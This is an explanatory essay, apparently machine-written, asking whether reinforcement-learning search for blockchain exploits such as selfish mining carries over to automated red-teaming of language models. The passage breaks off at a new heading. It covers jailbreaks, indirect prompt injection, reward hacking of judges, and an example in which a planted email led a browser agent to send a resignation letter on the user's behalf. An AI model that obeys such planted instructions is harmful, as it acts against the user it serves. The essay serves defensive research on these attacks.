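# Does reinforcement-learning exploit search in blockchain protocols transfer to automated red-teaming of AI systems?

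## The two kinds of search, and what transfer would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Since about 2019 researchers have used it to look for profitable ways of breaking the rules of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Since 2022 others have used it for a form of automated red-teaming, in which they train language models to attack AI systems so that developers can find, measure and fix faults. The two lines of work share a vocabulary and some algorithms, but success in the first may not predict success in the second. The most likely reasons are differences in the reward and in what the attacker can see of its target.

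### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning can train a program to play a card game. The state is the whole situation, including every card in every hand and the order of the deck. The program's observation is only its own hand and what is on the table. Its action is to play a card, and its reward is the points it wins. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses a card based on the observation. The program plays thousands of games, and the training algorithm keeps adjusting the network so that choices that came before high rewards become more likely.

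Nobody has to show the program a good move, but it learns whatever earns points. If the scoring software has a fault, the program may learn to exploit it and never learn to play well. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving the outcome the reward was meant to measure.

The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) defines it by four objects (S, A, P, R): the states, the actions, the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, and the expected reward R of each such step. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of R₀ + ηR₁ + η²R₂ + …, where η is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. When all four objects are known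 and the table of states is small, older algorithms can compute the best policy to any precision. RL is used when P or R is unknown or there are too many states to list. A neural network then replaces the table, and the resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to be the best.

### How a blockchain pays, and how a miner can cheat

Many computers jointly maintain a blockchain, with nobody in charge. They group transactions into blocks, link each block to the one before it, and follow a consensus protocol, the rules for agreeing on which blocks count. In Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a block reward in bitcoin plus the fees that users attached to their transactions. Ethereum and many other chains now use validators instead, who lock up currency as a deposit and earn rewards for proposing blocks and voting on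 them. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* that as long as every Bitcoin miner behaves honestly, each one's expected revenue is proportional to its computing power.

Selfish mining breaks that proportion. A miner who finds a block keeps it secret and builds on it while everyone else works on the public chain. When the public chain starts to catch up, the selfish miner releases the hidden blocks. The network adopts the longest chain, so it discards the honest miners' recent blocks, which then earn nothing.

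This is a very small RL problem. In the Bitcoin version that Hou and colleagues use, the attacker observes the lengths of its private chain and the public chain, along with a marker for the latest event. It has four actions: abandon the private chain, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish enough to tie, or wait. The attacker's reward is its long-run share of all block rewards, B_a / (B_a + B_o), where B_a is for the attacker's blocks and B_o is for everyone else's.

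### Smart contracts, and two ways to lose money in them

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Decentralised finance (DeFi) means lending, trading and similar services run by such programs. DeFi held about $150 billion in April 2022, according to *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021).

Transactions on these systems are atomic, meaning either every step succeeds or none takes effect, so a failed attack costs little more than a fee. Atomicity also makes flash loans possible, which let anyone borrow a very large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. *Clockwork Finance* (2021) stresses that contracts are also deterministic, meaning a given starting state and sequence of transactions always produce the same result. Someone with an accurate copy of the state can therefore calculate what an attack would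 earn without carrying it out.

A coding bug is a difference between what the programmer meant and what the program does, such as a mistyped line or a withdrawal function that pays out before it updates the balance. In an economic exploit, every contract may run exactly as written, and the attacker profits from how contracts interact or from the prices they rely on. The distinction is not always clear. In February 2020, an attacker took a flash loan and used it to place an order through the lending service bZx that was far too large for the exchange that had to fill it. The order pushed up the price of a bitcoin-backed token on that exchange, and the attacker sold borrowed tokens at the inflated price.

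Whether the attack exploited a bug mattered to the insurer Nexus Mutual, which covered faulty code in bZx but not faulty design. After some debate it paid. The designers had intended a check against just this kind of price movement, but a coding error let the attacker bypass it. *Clockwork Finance* treats attacks on faulty code and attacks on faulty design as one search, for a state of the system that the attacker can reach and in which the attacker profits. That view suits RL well, since the profit can serve as the reward and nobody has to decide whether the code or the design was at fault.

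Werner and colleagues classify exploits differently. They call an exploit "technical" if it fits into one atomic transaction or bundle, and "economic" only if it takes time and can fail and lose the attacker money. If a lending service uses the current price on an exchange, an attacker can distort that price and restore it within a single transaction, at almost no risk. If the service uses an average over time, the attacker has to keep the price distorted for a while and may lose money doing so. Both are economic exploits in the broader sense of the term. The distinction still matters for a learning program because other traders can react to the second kind of attack, so a simulator has to include assumptions about how they would react.

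### Red-teaming a chatbot and an agent

In red-teaming, people play the adversary against a system they want to protect. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company Anthropic to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs, and released 38,961 recorded attacks with their paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, automated red-teaming needs an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker writes an input, the target responds, and the judge, which may be a model or a fixed rule, decides whether the attack succeeded.

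In RL terms, the attacker model is the policy, the text it writes is the action, the target's response is the observation, and the judge's score is the reward. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a goal generator, which sets what the attacker should try to achieve. In the runs it reports, each round has four goals and twelve attempts at each. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same goal, then updates the attacker once.

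The main metric in this field is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or goals that the judge scores as successful. These two shares can be very different. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's report on its own trained attacker, counts a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works, so the rate can rise as the attacker gets more tries.

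The usual concern with a chatbot is a jailbreak, a user input meant to get around the restrictions on what the model may output. With an agent, a model that reads web pages, emails or files and acts on a user's behalf, there is also prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the content it reads are meant to divert it from the user's request. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions. Indirect injection is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

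OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example found by an RL-trained attacker. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

A program can check whether a letter was sent, but whether a chatbot's answer was harmful is a matter of judgement, so the reward often comes from another model. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, found that no single judge covered all the goals an injection might have. They had a language model write a separate yes-or-no question for each goal, and for injections they measured success by the judge's probability of "yes". Blockchain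 search can measure success more directly, by counting blocks, but there the doubt is whether the simulated network resembles the real one.

Observability, or how much of the target the attacker can see, also varies. A selfish miner sees the public chain but not a rival's hidden blocks. NIST's scale for attackers on AI systems ranges from white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including the model's weights, to black-box attackers, who have minimal knowledge. OpenAI's attacker on Atlas could read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users.

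### Two short histories

Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer introduced selfish mining in 2014. Two years later, as Li and colleagues recount, Ayelet Sapirshtein and co-authors modeled the miner's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP) and computed the best strategy. Newer protocols had too many states for that approach. SquirRL, first posted in December 2019 and published in 2021, replaced the exact calculation with deep RL. It was first tested on Bitcoin, where it came close to the known optimum, and then applied to settings where the best strategy was unknown.

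RL red-teaming of language models begins with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One model, the attacker, wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability r that each answer was offensive. Before RL training, the attacker's questions drew offensive answers 3.7% of the time. After RL training with a reward based on −log(1 − r), the rate exceeded 40% in the most aggressive setting. Both rates depend on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased.

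In that same setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found something that worked and kept repeating it. That would be fine for a selfish miner, which needs only one best strategy, but a developer who wants a list of different faults to fix has learned about only one. Perez and colleagues had included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and weakening it made the attacker more successful but its questions less varied.

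By July 2026, OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, with computing power on the scale of some of its largest RL runs. It trained against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure, but none if the attack alters something a realistic adversary could not. The defenders earn reward for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task.

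The two literatures share at least one author. Florian Tramèr is listed at Stanford on SquirRL and at ETH Zürich on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which is about testing language-model defences against attackers that adapt to them. He has since co-written a paper on RL for prompt injection, which *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) cites. Ideas could therefore pass from one field to the other, but this overlap is not evidence that a result in one predicts a result in the other.

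### Three things that could transfer

In the most literal sense, what would transfer is the trained attacker itself, the policy with everything it has learned. SquirRL's Bitcoin network takes in a few numbers about chain lengths and returns one of four moves. It cannot write text such as an email, so the claim fails in this form. The claim becomes testable if the attacker in both domains is a language model. A test would compare two copies of one model, only one of them trained on blockchain exploits, against AI targets that neither had met. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

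Red-teaming researchers do run tests roughly like this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker tested on goals absent from its training, with success measured differently than in training. Wallace and colleagues held back whole environments, target models and harnesses (the software through which the attacker works). Changing the measure matters as much as changing the target, because an attacker that has learned to fool one judge will keep appearing successful as long as that judge scores it.

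A search algorithm could transfer even if no trained attacker does. Both fields use RL, but that is weak evidence of transfer because both adopted existing general-purpose algorithms. Stronger evidence would be the same algorithm beating simpler search in both settings, given the same number of tries. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because rewards arrive differently in the two settings. Hou and colleagues thought RL suited blockchains partly because rewards arrive bit by bit, whereas in chess or Go the result comes only at the end. OpenAI says it chose RL because attacks on agents take many steps and the signal of success is sparse and late, which RL can handle. These reasons are compatible, but an algorithm that learned quickly from frequent rewards has not yet been shown to learn from rare ones, and OpenAI had to supply extra feedback by letting its attacker rehearse against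 a simulated agent.

The third candidate for transfer is a way of running and checking experiments. The SquirRL procedure is to build a simulator, fix what the attacker can see and do, decide how many adversaries there are, choose a reward and an algorithm, and train. Most of this has an obvious counterpart in red-teaming, except the check against a known optimum. In Bitcoin, the best attack by a lone selfish miner is computable, so researchers can tell when a training run falls short of it. With a language model, researchers compare their attacker with human red-teamers or other programs, which can show that it beats them but not how much it still misses.

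That gap matters most when the search finds nothing. Hou and colleagues warn that failing to find a profitable attack does not prove a protocol safe, and Perez and colleagues say much the same of their own method. In DeFi, a firm guarantee is sometimes possible, since *Clockwork Finance* can prove an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from the contracts it models. OpenAI concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes such guarantees hard to get.

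Transfer of method is the most modest of these claims and, on its face, the most plausible. Evidence for it would be a red-teaming experiment whose result changed because of a check borrowed from exploit search. For example, the success rate might drop when someone replaces the judge, or an attacker that did well in the simulator might fail against the live system.

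## Theory: what the mathematical models say about the best attack

The best attack by a lone selfish miner is computable because the miner's problem fits a Markov decision process with few states and known probabilities. Red-teaming also fits a decision process, and its best policy has a simple formula, but nobody can evaluate that formula for a real language model. A red team that followed it could also mostly repeat the same attacks.

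### Selfish mining as a decision process

A Markov decision process needs states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, write the state as (a, h, fork). The attacker has built a blocks since its private chain split from the public one, and the honest miners have built h blocks since then. The value of fork records whether the attacker can force a tie or has already forced one. Each step ends when someone finds a block. The attacker finds it with probability α, its share of the network's computing power, and the honest miners find it with probability 1 − α.

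| Action | When the attacker can take it | Effect | Blocks earned (attacker, honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Always | Drops its private blocks and joins the public chain | (0, h) |
| Override | a > h | Publishes h + 1 blocks, which replace the public ones | (h + 1, 0) |
| Match | a ≥ h, just after an honest miner finds a block | Publishes h blocks to force a tie | Depends on who finds the next block |
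| Wait | Always | Publishes nothing and keeps mining | (0, 0), unless a tie is under way |

The result of a tie depends on γ, the share of honest mining power that builds on the attacker's block. Suppose each side has one block and the attacker plays match. With probability α, the attacker finds the next block and can override. With probability γ(1 − α), an honest miner extends the attacker's block, which earns the attacker one block. With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), an honest miner extends the public block, and the attacker falls one block behind.

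Three entries are enough because the chance of finding a block at any moment does not depend on what happened before. The attacker therefore learns nothing useful from how the two chains reached their current lengths, and it has no reason to change its plan between blocks.

### What one fixed strategy earns

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, worked out the earnings of one particular policy. If the attacker has one secret block and the honest miners find one, it publishes and hopes to win the tie. If its lead drops from two blocks to one, it publishes everything and takes the win. If it falls behind, it gives up and adopts the public chain. Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the attacker would hold each possible lead, then added up the blocks each side would earn. The attacker's share of all accepted blocks is

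R = [α(1−α)²(4α + γ(1−2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2−α)α)].

With α = 0.4 and γ = 0, the numerator is 0.2304 − 0.064 = 0.1664 and the denominator is 0.344, so R is about 0.484. Honest mining would give the attacker 0.4.

The attacker gains because it loses a smaller proportion of its blocks than the honest miners do. Out of every 1,000 blocks found, the attacker finds 400 and the honest miners find 600. About 341 of the attacker's blocks and 364 of the honest miners' end up in the chain, and the network discards the other 295. Because the attacker loses blocks too, it profits only after Bitcoin makes the mining puzzle easier to bring the pace of accepted blocks back to one every ten minutes. From then on, the attacker collects 484 of every 1,000 accepted blocks.

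Before that adjustment, the attack loses money. *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018) calculates how long the miner should expect to wait for a profit. The earlier Markov models could not do this because the reward they used, the miner's share of blocks, does not measure time. This limit may not matter much for a patient attacker. Hou and colleagues found that, in Bitcoin, maximising the share of rewards and maximising rewards per unit of time were interchangeable over even moderate periods.

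The attack pays in the long run when R > α. For α below one half the denominator is positive, so both sides can be multiplied by it and divided by α:

(1−α)²(4α + γ(1−2α)) − α² > 1 − α − 2α² + α³.

Moving α² to the right-hand side leaves 1 − α − α² + α³ there, which factors into (1−α)²(1+α). The (1−α)² then cancels:

4α + γ(1−2α) > 1 + α, and therefore α > (1−γ)/(3−2γ).

An attacker who loses every tie (γ = 0) needs more than a third of the network's mining power. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 25%, and at γ = 1 it is zero. Eyal and Sirer thought Bitcoin was close to γ = 1, because an attacker could plant relay nodes that spread its block faster than a competitor's. They proposed that miners choose at random between chains of equal length, which would hold γ at 0.5.

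### From a good strategy to the best one

That threshold applies to one strategy, and a miner below it might still profit from another. Standard solvers for Markov decision processes can determine whether such a strategy exists. They give every state a provisional value, then calculate for each action the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that could follow. The best action's total becomes the state's new value, and the solver repeats this until the values settle.

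Sapirshtein and colleagues faced two complications. The first was that these solvers maximise a sum of rewards, while a selfish miner wants to maximise a ratio, its share of accepted blocks. So they guessed the best achievable share, ρ, then gave the attacker a reward of 1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks and subtracted ρ for each honest one. If the best policy under these rewards averages zero, the guess was right. A positive average means ρ was too low and a negative one means it was too high, so repeatedly halving the range of possible values soon finds the answer.

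The other complication was that chains can grow without limit. Sapirshtein and colleagues capped them, usually at 75 blocks, which leaves at most about 17,000 states. They solved one version that gives an attacker who reaches the cap too little reward and another that gives too much. The true optimum must lie between the two results, a kind of guarantee that few other parts of attack research have.

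The best policy improves only modestly on Eyal and Sirer's strategy. With γ = 0 and 47.5% of the power, it earns a share of 0.802, compared with 0.783 for theirs. With exactly a third of the power, it earns 0.337, while theirs only breaks even. Much of the difference comes from continuing to mine on a secret chain that has fallen behind. An attacker with about a third of the power and one secret block keeps mining when the public chain has two blocks, and gives up only when it has three.

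Analysis with the same solver also showed a weakness in the proposed fix, random tie-breaking. Under this rule, an attacker can force a tie even without a block ready in advance, so catching up from behind becomes more attractive. The best strategy lowers the threshold from 25% to 23.21%. Eyal and Sirer had tested their defence against the attack they knew about, which made it look slightly stronger than it was. Li and colleagues list 0.232 as the threshold for Bitcoin generally, but in the original paper it applies to the modified tie-breaking rule.

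### Several miners who cannot see each other's blocks

If two miners withhold blocks, neither can see how long the other's private chain is. Hou and colleagues model this as a partially observed Markov game, in which each player has its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. In mining, the state is the full tree of blocks, and an observation function gives each player a view of it that leaves out its rivals' private chains.

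The miner now has to infer the hidden blocks from what it has seen and when, so it needs more than a few numbers describing the present. An ordinary solver's transition table grows with |S|²·|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If the miner remembers t₀ past observations and a clock with T values, the table grows with (|S|T)^(t₀+2)·|A|. With only 100 states, ten clock values and three remembered observations, the table has 10¹⁵ entries per action instead of 10⁴.

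If the rivals are also learning, the transition probabilities keep changing, and a best strategy can be defined only against specified opponents. Theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Li and colleagues report proofs that solving the mining game is computationally hard and that, in one version of the game, honest mining is an equilibrium as long as the attackers have less than 33% of the mining power.

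A lone attacker can never do worse by seeing more, since it can ignore whatever it does not need, but with several players, one can do worse when others see more too. Hou and colleagues show this with a small voting game. A, B and C each vote 0 or 1, A votes at random, and C earns as many points as there are votes on the winning side. If B and C see A's vote first and B always votes against it, C earns exactly 2. If all three vote at random without seeing any votes, they agree a quarter of the time, and C averages 2.25. C does worse when it sees A's vote because B sees it too. Giving every attacker more information therefore does not necessarily make a test more cautious.

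### Red-teaming as a decision process

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines red-teaming as a search for a varied set of texts that lead the target to give unsafe answers. The target is a black box that the attacker may query a fixed number of times. An answer counts as unsafe if it meets some criterion, usually a classifier score above a threshold.

The reward in the early RL work is narrower. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues it is

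R = −β_safe·B_safe(x, y) − β_KL·log(π_θ(x|w) / π_ref(x|w)).

The attacker π_θ receives an instruction w and writes a text x, and the target responds with y. B_safe is a classifier's score for how safe the response is. The last term penalises the attacker for drifting from π_ref, a reference model that is usually the attacker as it was before training. The β coefficients set the weights. The reward does not depend on what the attacker has found before.

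As a decision process, this problem has fewer steps than the miner's but vastly more possible actions. The attacker picks a whole text and collects its reward in a single step. Even if a text has only 20 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts.

The problem has real states again when the attacker holds a longer conversation with a chatbot or plants text for an agent to read later. The state then includes everything the target has read and any private reasoning it has done. An attacker who sees only the replies can't observe all of this, much as a miner can't see a rival's hidden blocks. If the defender is also learning, the problem becomes a partially observed game, and the optimal strategy found for mining is no longer good evidence that theory can find one here.

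### Why the best policy repeats itself

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that, without the drift penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best text. If several texts tie for best, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way, including putting it all on one. This holds even with a perfect judge and an attacker that has tried every text.

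The usual remedy is to maximise expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence is the average, over texts the attacker writes, of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. For a fixed instruction, setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

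r(x) − β[log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + 1] + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts. The optimum is the reference model with every probability scaled up or down according to the reward.

The scaling is exponential, so small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose the reference model produces five types of attack equally often, and one earns a reward of 1.0 while the other four earn 0.9. The odds of the first type against any one of the others are then exp(0.1/β).

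| β | Odds against each other type | Share of the first type | Share of each other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 22% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 40% | 14.9% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 65% | 8.8% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 97% | 0.7% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the optimum cannot collapse, in the sense that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too for any β above zero. This is correct, but it doesn't help a red team much. In this example, seeing all five attack types takes about 11 random draws on average from the reference model, but about 318 from the optimal attacker at β = 0.02.

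*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward-maximising objective itself, which the KL penalty counteracts only if carefully tuned. That seems to describe the example better. The penalty keeps the attacker near its starting point, so any variety it preserves was already in the reference model.

Zhao and colleagues object to ranking attacks by their scores. They see little reason to prefer an attack that scores 0.96 for toxicity to one that scores 0.83, especially when the classifier is imperfect and a person might rank the two the other way round. In the penalised optimum with β = 0.02, that gap would make the higher-scoring attack about 665 times as likely as the other, other things being equal. They instead treat the safety score as a constraint that the attacks must satisfy on average, and use the reward to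 encourage novelty.

A simpler idea is to score every success as 1 and every failure as 0, so that all five types in the example would keep their equal shares at the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training would reach that optimum. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with all the failures removed, which a real network may be unable to represent exactly. When β is small, the best policy the network can represent is whichever succeeds most often, however little variety it has, and memorising one successful text is an easy way to succeed every time. The paper's prediction is qualitative. Experiments on language models have measured losses of variety directly.

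### One attack or many

One selfish-mining strategy that earns a miner with 30% of the mining power more than 30% of the rewards is enough to show that the protocol pays miners to break its rules, and finding a second adds little to the proof. One successful attack on a chatbot also proves that the chatbot can fail, but the developer then has to repair it, and training it to resist one type of attack may leave other types working.

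Repeating the search after every repair would narrow this difference. In the five-type example, once the developer has blocked the first type, the optimal attacker divides its attempts equally among the remaining four. Research on random tie-breaking followed a similar pattern, in which Eyal and Sirer proposed a new rule and Sapirshtein and colleagues calculated the best attack on it. But the five-type example is favorable to this approach. If the types had earned 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the optimal attacker at β = 0.02 would have concentrated on a single type in each round, so finding all five would have taken five rounds of training and repair.

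A red team also has trouble knowing when to stop. It has the formula for π*, but to calculate Z it would need to know the reward of every possible text. It has no list of attack types in advance either, so after finding three kinds of failure, it cannot tell from the formula how many more the target has.

### What the models leave out

The mining thresholds are calculated on the assumption that every block reaches everyone before the next one appears. Sapirshtein and colleagues show that with any communication delay the threshold disappears, so a miner of any size has some strategy that beats honest mining. Delays occasionally produce long accidental races between two chains. A miner who is one block behind in such a race has many blocks at stake, so trying to catch up is sometimes worthwhile. Small miners rarely get this opportunity, and the proof doesn't show that the profit would be large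 enough to matter.

Delay can also make a particular attack harder. *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, a post on the Delving Bitcoin forum, describes a simulation of Eyal and Sirer's strategy in which blocks take time to spread. The threshold was between 36% and 37% instead of one third. In one run of 100 simulated days, a selfish miner with 40% of the mining power got 46.9% of the blocks, slightly less than the 48.4% given by the formula. This is compatible with the proof because the proof allows the miner any strategy, while the simulation tests only one.

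Hou and colleagues also leave out transaction fees, electricity costs and changes in the coin's price. Price changes could matter a great deal, since a miner caught undermining Bitcoin might be paid in a coin that was losing value. Eyal and Sirer predicted that rational miners would join a profitable selfish pool until it controlled the network, and warned in 2013 that some pools were already large enough to profit from selfish mining. Hou and colleagues later noted that nobody had observed selfish mining in practice. They could not say whether this was because of competition among strategic miners or something outside the model. An incentive to attack in the model is good evidence of a design flaw, but much weaker evidence of what miners will do.

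The red-teaming model assumes the reward is correct, although the judges that assign it make mistakes. Its basic form has no term for how serious a failure is or the resources an attempt uses. The model also usually treats the target as fixed. Extending the formula to long exchanges requires assuming that each action has a predictable result. Under that assumption, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same exponential form for whole sequences of actions, but a chatbot that samples its replies at random violates it.

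The formula also describes the policy that training should reach, but training may not reach it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimise only an approximation of the penalised objective. They also learn from the texts the attacker writes, whereas the solver for selfish mining covers every state in its table. Suppose the reference model writes a successful attack once in a billion texts, and everything else fails. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β = 0.02, the optimal policy would use the successful attack almost every time. But an attacker that started from the reference model and made a million attempts would have about a 99.9% chance of never writing that attack, and without a success it would have no reward to learn from.

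## Simulated consensus protocols: what trained attackers found

An agent learning selfish mining succeeds often during training because it has only four possible moves, someone finds a block at every step, and even random play wins some races. That made Bitcoin a good first test for SquirRL. In the harder settings that Hou and colleagues tried next, the results depend much more on the simulator's design.

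### The parts of SquirRL

For Bitcoin, the simulator uses the same mining model as Sapirshtein and colleagues, where α is the attacker's share of the mining power and γ is its support among honest miners in a tie. Hou and colleagues expected building the simulator to take most of the effort in any new application.

A neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, but the full tree of blocks keeps growing, and much of it is old branches that no longer matter. People therefore summarize the tree in a short list of numbers, called features. SquirRL's rule is that two situations with the same features should be worth about the same to the attacker. The features have to cover how likely the attacker's chain is to win, how much it would earn, and which moves are allowed. In Bitcoin, the three features (a, h, fork) are enough.

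Ethereum, which still used mining at the time, needed more features because it paid a partial reward for "uncles", blocks that had lost a race but that a later block cited. For each of the last six blocks of the main chain, the features record whether an uncited uncle is attached and, if so, who mined the uncle. With three possibilities for each of the six blocks and a cap of 20 on each chain's length, there are about 291,600 states, more than many exact solvers can handle.

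A lone attacker tries to maximise its long-run share of accepted blocks. When several miners learn at once, miner i instead scores

(1 − αᵢ)xᵢ − αᵢyᵢ

at each step, where xᵢ is the number of accepted blocks it gains and yᵢ the number that go to everyone else. This is close to the device Sapirshtein and colleagues used to turn a ratio into a sum, except that the miner's own share of the power replaces the guess ρ. A miner who earns exactly its fair share averages zero, so a positive average means that breaking the rules pays.

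Hou and colleagues trained the lone attacker with a dueling deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each move and picks the move with the highest value. In a small Bitcoin test, it settled on a strategy after roughly 100,000 steps, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each move directly, took about ten times as many. But a Q-network can fail when the other miners are also learning, because the same move in the same situation no longer leads to the same results. PPO can have this problem too, but it was more stable, so they used it for several attackers.

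None of this required much hardware. Hou and colleagues used 20 machines of a type that rented for $0.52 an hour in 2020, or about $10 an hour for all of them.

### One attacker

In Bitcoin with γ = 0.5, SquirRL mined honestly whenever it had less than 25% of the mining power. Above 25%, it earned within 1% of the known optimum, and Hou and colleagues report that this took little tuning. The honest mining below 25% is as important a result as the earnings above it, because a search that returned an attack at every level of mining power could not be used to find the threshold.

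Ethereum had no known optimal strategy to compare SquirRL with. SquirRL beat the published selfish-mining strategies, but so did Bitcoin's optimal strategy when Hou and colleagues simply applied it to Ethereum. SquirRL outperformed that strategy by 0.4% to 1.0% for attackers with 25% to 45% of the mining power. It did so by holding on to its secret chain longer, since a failed attack gives uncle rewards to the honest miners.

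Hou and colleagues also tested SquirRL with an attacker whose share of the mining power keeps changing. They trained it on random fluctuations, and chose the size of those fluctuations before looking at any real data. They then collected about a month of hourly estimates of total mining power for four currencies that use Bitcoin's rules. The simulated attacker started with 40% of the power and kept its own machines running at a constant rate, so its share changed as other miners joined and left. The table gives its average share of rewards over 100 runs.

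| Currency | Honest mining | Eyal and Sirer's strategy | Best strategy for constant power | SquirRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.398 | 0.540 | 0.566 | 0.585 |
| Monacoin | 0.407 | 0.552 | 0.594 | 0.602 |
| Vertcoin | 0.406 | 0.554 | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| Litecoin | 0.408 | 0.564 | 0.603 | 0.608 |

SquirRL came out ahead in all four, but Hou and colleagues describe its lead over the constant-power strategy as within statistical error. That may understate the Bitcoin result, though it comes from only one month of data. The gap there is 0.019, and a standard deviation of about 0.02 across the 100 repetitions leaves the averages uncertain by only about 0.002. The constant-power strategy already delivers at least about nine-tenths of SquirRL's gain over honest mining, so an attacker without RL would have lost little.

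### Several attackers

The multi-player experiments were harder to interpret. SquirRL passed an easy test, a game in which two mining pools send miners to sabotage each other. Its strategies and rewards came within 0.01 of the known Nash equilibrium. But that game lasts a single step and has no hidden blocks, so the result is weak evidence about selfish mining with several attackers.

For selfish mining, Hou and colleagues began with a standard assumption from cryptography, the rushing adversary, which sees the honest parties' moves before choosing its own. This is supposed to be cautious because it favours the attacker. They simulated two strategic miners, one playing the best lone-miner strategy and the other learning with SquirRL. When each had 20% of the mining power, the learner did slightly worse than an honest miner.

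The cause was the simulator's turn order, not poor training. The simulator treated the honest miner as part of the environment, which let it publish a new block before either attacker could act. An attacker that found a block had to wait for its next turn to publish it. It could see the honest miner's move but could not publish as quickly, so it could not copy honest behaviour exactly, as a real miner always can. Even by playing the honest strategy, the learner would therefore have done worse than the honest miner.

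Hou and colleagues changed the timing by making the honest miner a player with a fixed strategy and allowing a new block only once every four turns. The honest miner publishes on the turn after a block appears, which gives the attackers time to respond before the next one. In this version, the learner always did better than an honest miner.

The new timing made training much harder, since most turns brought no block and the results of a decision came later. PPO's default settings did poorly. Hou and colleagues trained for about two million episodes, up from 532,000, and lengthened the gap between blocks in stages. They started games from positions produced by the known selfish-mining strategy. They also made future rewards count for more, so a reward 100 turns away kept 74% of its value instead of 37%.

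For part of the training, the miners also received a small, shrinking bonus for waiting instead of publishing. The researchers added it to push the miners towards selfish mining, reasoning that a search for weaknesses should lean towards dishonest play. The bonus stopped after 1.6 million episodes, and from then on the miners were rewarded only for blocks. The people who provided all this help already knew roughly what a good attack looked like.

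With two attackers, the learner beat the best lone-miner strategy when its rival played it, so that strategy is not a Nash equilibrium. Hou and colleagues might have concluded that it was if they had let the miners choose only between that strategy and honest mining. They criticise earlier work on "semi-selfish" mining for this kind of restriction.

When three attackers learned at once, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly. In one run, where each had 17.3% of the mining power, an attacker began forcing more ties, immediately lost reward, and soon returned to honest mining. Hou and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium for three or more strategic miners. The bias towards selfish play makes the result more convincing, because it encouraged the miners to find an attack.

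It is still a null result, and other evidence suggests the opposite. The survey by Li and colleagues cites simulations in which the threshold fell as the number of attackers rose, although those attackers could hide at most two blocks.

### An attack that combines mining and voting

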